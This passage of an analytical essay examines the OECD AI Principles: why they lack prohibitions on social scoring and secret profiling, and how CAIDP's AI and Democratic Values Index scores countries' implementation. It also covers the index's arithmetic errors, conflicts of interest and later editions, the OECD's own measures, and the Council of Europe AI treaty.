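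Both statements come from CSISAC, and outside accounts do not confirm the stronger one. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) mentioned civil society as one of several communities represented in the expert group. A summary of a 2021 event, published by the OECD (2022), credits South Korea with an important role because it chaired both the expert group and the committee. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) discusses the Universal Guidelines and the OECD principles one after the other, but it connects the OECD principles with the OECD's own earlier work on privacy and corporate governance. The Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports the Recommendation's adoption and notes that more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had by then endorsed the guidelines, without saying that the guidelines led to the Recommendation.

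No government delegate, company representative or independent scholar seems to have published an account that supports the claim of a "key role". This is only weak evidence against the claim, since few members of the group have published anything detailed about the meetings.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, gave a more useful account of a later campaign by reporting its losses along with its gains. It had lobbied for two years over the text of OECD guidance for companies on identifying and dealing with harm from AI. The OECD published the guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. OECD Watch welcomed the emphasis on consulting the people affected, but was disappointed that the guidance did not list the many kinds of harm AI can do or address governments that might misuse AI for repression.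 CSISAC published no comparable account in 2019, so nobody outside the process can tell which demands it fought for and which it dropped.

### Why there are no red lines

The public record does not show whether anyone proposed a prohibition in the expert group or whether a government objected to one. The case for leaving out red lines therefore rests on general arguments for a broad text.

The OECD's Council makes recommendations by mutual agreement of the member countries, so a single government could have held up a ban. A broad text was also easier for other countries to join. A contributor to The Hill argued that the EU expert group's guidelines might not spread beyond Europe, whereas any nation that shared democratic values could sign up to the OECD principles. By May 2024 the OECD counted 47 adherents to the principles, including the EU.

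Supporters also value flexibility. According to *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's blog that does not necessarily give its official view, each government can adapt the principles to its own circumstances because they are non-binding. General wording can also cover harms that the text does not list. *The Gender Code* (2025) calls the Recommendation "a brief and general document", but finds that people could invoke its values against gender bias in many settings. A ban, by contrast, needs precise definitions, and the OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system after four years.

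The argument from innovation is less convincing here. In the preamble, the Council favours a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". That is a reason to be careful about restricting commercial products, but it has little bearing on whether a state should give each citizen a general-purpose score.

Critics reply that such principles are not binding. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* (2021) describes adherence to them as "fragmented at best" and finds no effective means of enforcement. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung argued in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* that leadership belongs to those who develop legal obligations rather than more ethical guidelines.

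This is a fair criticism of Recommendations in general, but a prohibition would not have answered it, because a ban in a non-binding text is also non-binding. A ban would have added a clear standard, since anyone can ask whether a government keeps a general-purpose score on its citizens. Without one, a government accused of lacking "appropriate" safeguards can always argue about what is appropriate.

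Non-binding texts can also influence law. According to the OECD's 2024 report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. The AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, which European lawmakers had to add themselves because the OECD text contains no such ban.

The OECD text omits both prohibitions, but governments would have found the ban on secret profiling harder to accept than the ban on unitary scoring. The guideline on secret profiling applies to every institution, with no exception for the police or intelligence agencies, so many governments could not have signed it without changing what they do. Rotenberg named no OECD member that kept a unitary score, and if none did, a ban would have required very little change from the members. The need for agreement is therefore a poor explanation for omitting the scoring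 ban, though it is a good one for omitting the profiling ban.

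## How Rotenberg scored countries against the principles

On 31 May 2019, nine days after the OECD adopted its AI principles, EPIC submitted comments asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to implement them. EPIC based its request on the United States having signed the principles. By the end of 2020, Rotenberg had taken a similar approach on a larger scale, publishing a score for each of 30 governments.

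In the summer of 2020, Rotenberg and Nguyen Tuan, the head of a policy group called the Boston Global Forum, launched the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) at the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston. CAIDP published its index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), that December. Rotenberg edited it, and 23 volunteers did the research in a few months.

In the preface, Rotenberg traced the idea back almost thirty years to a survey called *Privacy and Human Rights*. The US State Department's annual human rights reports contained a single question about privacy. A few privacy advocates added their own questions, did independent research and handed out the result, a couple of dozen stapled pages, at conferences. The last edition, in 2006, had more than 1,100 pages. According to Rotenberg, *Privacy and Human Rights* publicly criticized governments that violated human rights,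 and privacy commissioners discussed it at their annual meetings. The early editions left readers to judge each country's practices, and ratings came later. The AI index had ratings and rankings from the start.

### Twelve questions and one worked example

CAIDP assessed the 25 largest economies and five other countries it considered influential: Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. Researchers drafted a report on each country from public sources, and the team discussed the drafts at weekly meetings. CAIDP also answered twelve questions about each country. A yes earned one point, a "partly" earned half a point, and a no or an unclear answer earned nothing. Every question had equal weight, so the highest possible score was 12.

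Only the first two questions, on endorsement and implementation, are directly about the OECD principles. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," Rotenberg wrote. To decide whether a government was implementing the principles, CAIDP began with the OECD's own reporting, which it called "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive", and then turned to government documents, news articles and reports by campaign groups.

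The table uses the United States as an example of how CAIDP scored a country. CAIDP did not publish a reason for each answer, so the last column gives the most likely reason, based on its report on the United States.

| Question | US answer | Points | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the country endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles? | Yes | 1 | It signed up in May 2019 |
| 2. Is it implementing them? | Partly | 0.5 | Two presidential orders set out similar values, but no legal framework puts safeguards into effect |
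| 3. Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Yes | 1 | It has |
| 4. Is it implementing the Declaration? | Yes | 1 | It generally ranks highly on human rights |
| 5. Can the public participate meaningfully in making AI policy? | Partly | 0.5 | Agencies invite comments, but a national security commission on AI tried to deliberate in secret |
| 6. Are materials on AI policy readily available? | Yes | 1 | The government releases its final policy proposals |
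| 7. Is there independent oversight of AI? | Partly | 0.5 | There is no privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on several complaints |
| 8. Does national policy include fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights? | Yes | 1 | Presidential orders and guidance to agencies cover these goals |
| 9. Is there a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Partly | 0.5 | No general right exists, but a new California law covers the logic of automated decisions |
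| 10. Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Partly | 0.5 | Several cities had banned their agencies from using facial recognition |
| 11. Has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | No | 0 | CAIDP identified no similar policy |
| 12. Did its data protection agency sponsor two resolutions on AI by the world's privacy commissioners? | No | 0 | No US agency sponsored either |
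| **Total** | | **7.5** | |

CAIDP had good grounds for the criticism behind the half point for public participation, because a federal court had ordered the security commission to open its records and meetings. But EPIC had brought that case, and CAIDP's director had led EPIC until recently.

CAIDP then grouped the totals into five tiers on a curve. It published no fixed boundaries, so a country's tier depended partly on how other countries scored. The United States scored 7.5, which put it in Tier III.

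### Germany first, Kazakhstan last

Germany was the only country in Tier I, with 10.5 points. Canada followed with 9.5, and France, Italy and Spain had 9.0 each. China scored 5.0 and was in Tier IV with Russia and Mexico. Kazakhstan came last with 2.5.

Germany scored 10.5, the highest score possible in practice. CAIDP decided that no country had fully implemented the OECD principles, and it gave no country a full point for supporting the Universal Guidelines or the Social Contract, because governments had no formal way to endorse either. Countries could therefore earn at most half a point on each of these three questions.

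The OECD principles contributed little to the differences between countries. Twenty-five of the 30 countries got a yes for endorsement, and every country except Kazakhstan got "partly" for implementation. Germany and China each earned 1.5 points on these two questions. Their 5.5-point gap came entirely from the other ten, with three of those points coming from the questions on independent oversight, a legal right to algorithmic transparency, and the privacy commissioners' resolutions. The scores provide a good deal of information about a country's data protection law and human rights record, but almost none about how well it keeps to the OECD text compared with other signatories.

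Countries also got a yes for endorsement if they had made only the weaker G20 commitment, so China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia got the same point as the countries that had signed the OECD Recommendation.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Some of the sums are wrong. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Russia's add up to 6.0, not the printed 5.0, and other countries with 6.0 were one tier higher, in Tier III. The totals for Poland and Turkey in the grid of answers differ from those in the ranking. Volunteers working quickly will make such mistakes, and Rotenberg invited corrections. But many neighbours in the ranking were only half a point apart, so even small errors could affect their order.

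CAIDP gave Saudi Arabia a yes for meaningful public participation in AI policy and the United Kingdom a no, even though it wrote in its evaluation of the United Kingdom that the AI strategy was open and "public participation is encouraged". A reader can't reconstruct how the team reached either answer. The methodology does not describe having two researchers answer the questions separately, which would have shown how often they disagreed. The answer "partly" adds to the problem because it covers everything between a token effort and near-complete success.

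Two questions also measured support for documents connected to the people behind the index. Rotenberg had helped draft the Universal Guidelines. The Social Contract came from the Boston Global Forum, and Michael Dukakis had founded both the forum and the institute that published the index. CAIDP was open about using these texts as aspirational goals, but a government that read both carefully and disagreed with them would lose points.

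Formal policy generally counted for more than practice. China got a full point because its national AI policy included goals such as fairness and transparency, while Estonia and Poland got no points on that question. Countries subject to the EU's data protection regulation automatically received a yes for algorithmic transparency. CAIDP said it would investigate in a later review whether they had put the right to algorithmic transparency into practice.

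None of CAIDP's questions covered how a government's own systems had treated people, so the scoring could miss failures such as the British exam scandal of 2020. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to estimate results, and nearly 40 per cent of students had their grades reduced. The calculations favoured the elite, and the government withdrew the system after protests and a legal challenge. CAIDP described all this in its report on the United Kingdom but still gave the country 8.5, the same score as Japan and Switzerland, and the same "partly" for implementing the principles that almost every other country received.

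CAIDP acknowledged that there was far more information about what governments intended than about what they had done. Pam Dixon, who worked on the first two editions, drew a similar distinction between strategies "on the books" and their implementation "on the ground" in World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022). The country reports describe some of that implementation. They are a better guide than the scores, which compress the same material into twelve answers.

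### The principles' makers as judges

Like Dixon, others on the research team had been involved in making the principles, including Wonki Min, who had chaired the expert group, and Anne Carblanc, formerly of the OECD, to whom Rotenberg gave special thanks in the preface. Suso Baleato, CSISAC's other representative in the expert group, was one of the outside reviewers.

These people knew the text and what its signatories had meant by it, which is useful for judging implementation, but they also had a stake in its success. One of the first edition's main findings was that, among hundreds of ethical frameworks, only the OECD/G20 principles had "significantly shaped the policies and practices of national governments". That may be true, but several members of the team had helped make the principles, and the scores offer little support for the finding. Nearly every country got "partly", including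 four that had not endorsed the principles, so the scores can't show that endorsement changed anything.

The difficulty became more serious in the 2023 edition. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's (CAIDP) *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) now gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top scores for implementing the principles because they had been "central to the development and implementation" of the framework, but helping to write a standard is not evidence that a country follows it. CAIDP's list of former members shows that Min, a former South Korean vice-minister, served on its board from 2021 to 2023. Nothing published suggests that he influenced his country's score. An outside assessor would have used a different criterion and avoided the question.

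That year CAIDP also tied the answer on whether a country had implemented the Universal Declaration to the ratings of Freedom House, a US group that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Different researchers should now reach the same answer, although the rating covers a country's freedom in general and may reveal little about its use of AI.

### From 30 countries to 90

The index grew to 50 countries in February 2022, 75 in 2023 and 80 in April 2024. (Until 2025, CAIDP named editions after the year they covered, not the year of publication, so its 2022 edition was published in 2023.) The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), published in April and again covering 80 countries, ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. By then April Yoder, a historian, had become editor-in-chief, and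 more than 1,000 people from CAIDP's training courses had contributed.

The newest edition (2026) covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a presentation in Toronto on 11 May, Rotenberg (2026) put Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I and Germany in Tier II. Russia and India were in Tier IV with China, which had also been in that tier in 2020.

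The United States returned to Tier III, which Rotenberg called a significant downgrade. He blamed the Trump administration for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, cutting safety research and withdrawing from international commitments. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws might have kept the country in the middle of the ranking. Both explanations could be right. California's privacy law and city bans on facial recognition had probably already earned the United States some of its half points in 2020.

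Comparisons between years require care because the questions have changed. CAIDP no longer scores countries on whether they support the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract. It now scores them on whether they have endorsed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and implemented UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Germany's fall from first place may be partly due to the new questions and to the 2023 decision to give four other countries full marks for implementation.

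In Toronto, Rotenberg described the index as relying on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". That description fits the questions about endorsement much better than the other questions. For example, he listed Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the country's strengths on one slide, as "in progress", but stated on another that the bill had failed to pass Parliament in 2024. The failed bill protects nobody, though Canada may deserve its place for other reasons, such as its privacy law and its rules on automated decisions by government.

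### What the OECD measures instead

The OECD published its own reports on implementation of the principles in 2021 and 2023, surveying national policies. ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain* reports that the OECD found more than 50 national AI strategies, whereas only Canada, Finland and Japan had one in 2017. The OECD also found many national ethics frameworks built on values such as accountability and fairness. The growth is impressive, but those three countries had strategies before the principles existed, and others might have written theirs without them.

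Such surveys depend heavily on what governments choose to report. *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD* describes what governments entered in the OECD's online policy observatory. Germany listed its joint AI research with France, but many countries took part in similar international projects without reporting them. A gap in the database may mean only that an official never filled in the entry. Governments also have little reason to report a system that went wrong.

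For its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) gathered Adherents' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It also described its guidance on each of the five recommendations to governments. This is useful to a ministry looking for help, but a citizen cannot use it to judge whether that ministry respects the five values.

In February 2026 the OECD introduced the OECD.AI Index, which looks more like Rotenberg's measure. The OECD (2026) aims to use it to measure national AI capabilities and track progress in implementing the Recommendation, combining data from the observatory with new indicators. The index's 28 indicators are grouped under the five recommendations to governments, with no separate heading for the five values.

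CAIDP left out patents, publications, investment and effects on employment, which it considered measures of the AI economy. A government that doubled its research budget and trained thousands of engineers could expect to do better in the OECD's index but not in CAIDP's. It could expect that OECD improvement even if its benefits agency refused claims without explaining why, and the refusals might not affect its CAIDP score either, provided that the country had a law on algorithmic transparency.

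Both measures largely leave out companies, although the five values apply to them too. CAIDP said it did not evaluate private firms, and the OECD's indicators concern countries. Researchers would have to examine a sample of working systems, public and private, to find out whether people receive the explanations and safeguards in the principles. That would be slower and more expensive than reading policy documents, and companies might refuse to co-operate.

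### From principles to a treaty

Rotenberg proposed binding law as the remedy for weak implementation. He wrote in the 2020 preface that progress towards trustworthy AI "will require new legal instruments", although none of the index's five recommendations that year called for a treaty. By 2023 there were eight recommendations, and the last called for a comprehensive, legally binding convention on AI.

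The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes every EU country and many others, was negotiating an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it opened for signature in September 2024. CAIDP campaigned for the treaty and, by Rotenberg's account, contributed to the drafting. CAIDP listed support for the treaty first among its 2025 recommendations. It also asked again for prohibitions on AI systems that undermine human rights and for a duty to terminate systems, demands that the OECD had left out of its principles in 2019.

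Yoder and Randolph (2025) explained this shift in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*. They saw near-global agreement on values such as transparency, accountability and fairness, but implementation and enforcement remained the main challenges. On that view, another declaration would add little. Rotenberg noted in 2026 that the treaty, unlike the OECD principles, is legally binding. It requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights and to provide remedies for harm, and countries outside the Council of Europe can join.

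One of CAIDP's twelve measures is whether a government has endorsed the treaty, so CAIDP is again scoring governments on a cause it promotes. This measure is easier to defend than the old question about the Universal Guidelines, because a government can sign a treaty and anyone can check whether it has.

The treaty's other duties do not bind a government that has signed until it also ratifies the treaty and the treaty is in force. Rotenberg counted 45 countries that had signed or ratified the treaty by May 2026, but he still listed as an open question whether enough of them would ratify it to bring it into force. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, and Rotenberg said the Trump administration had since "effectively abandoned its commitments" under both the treaty and the OECD principles.
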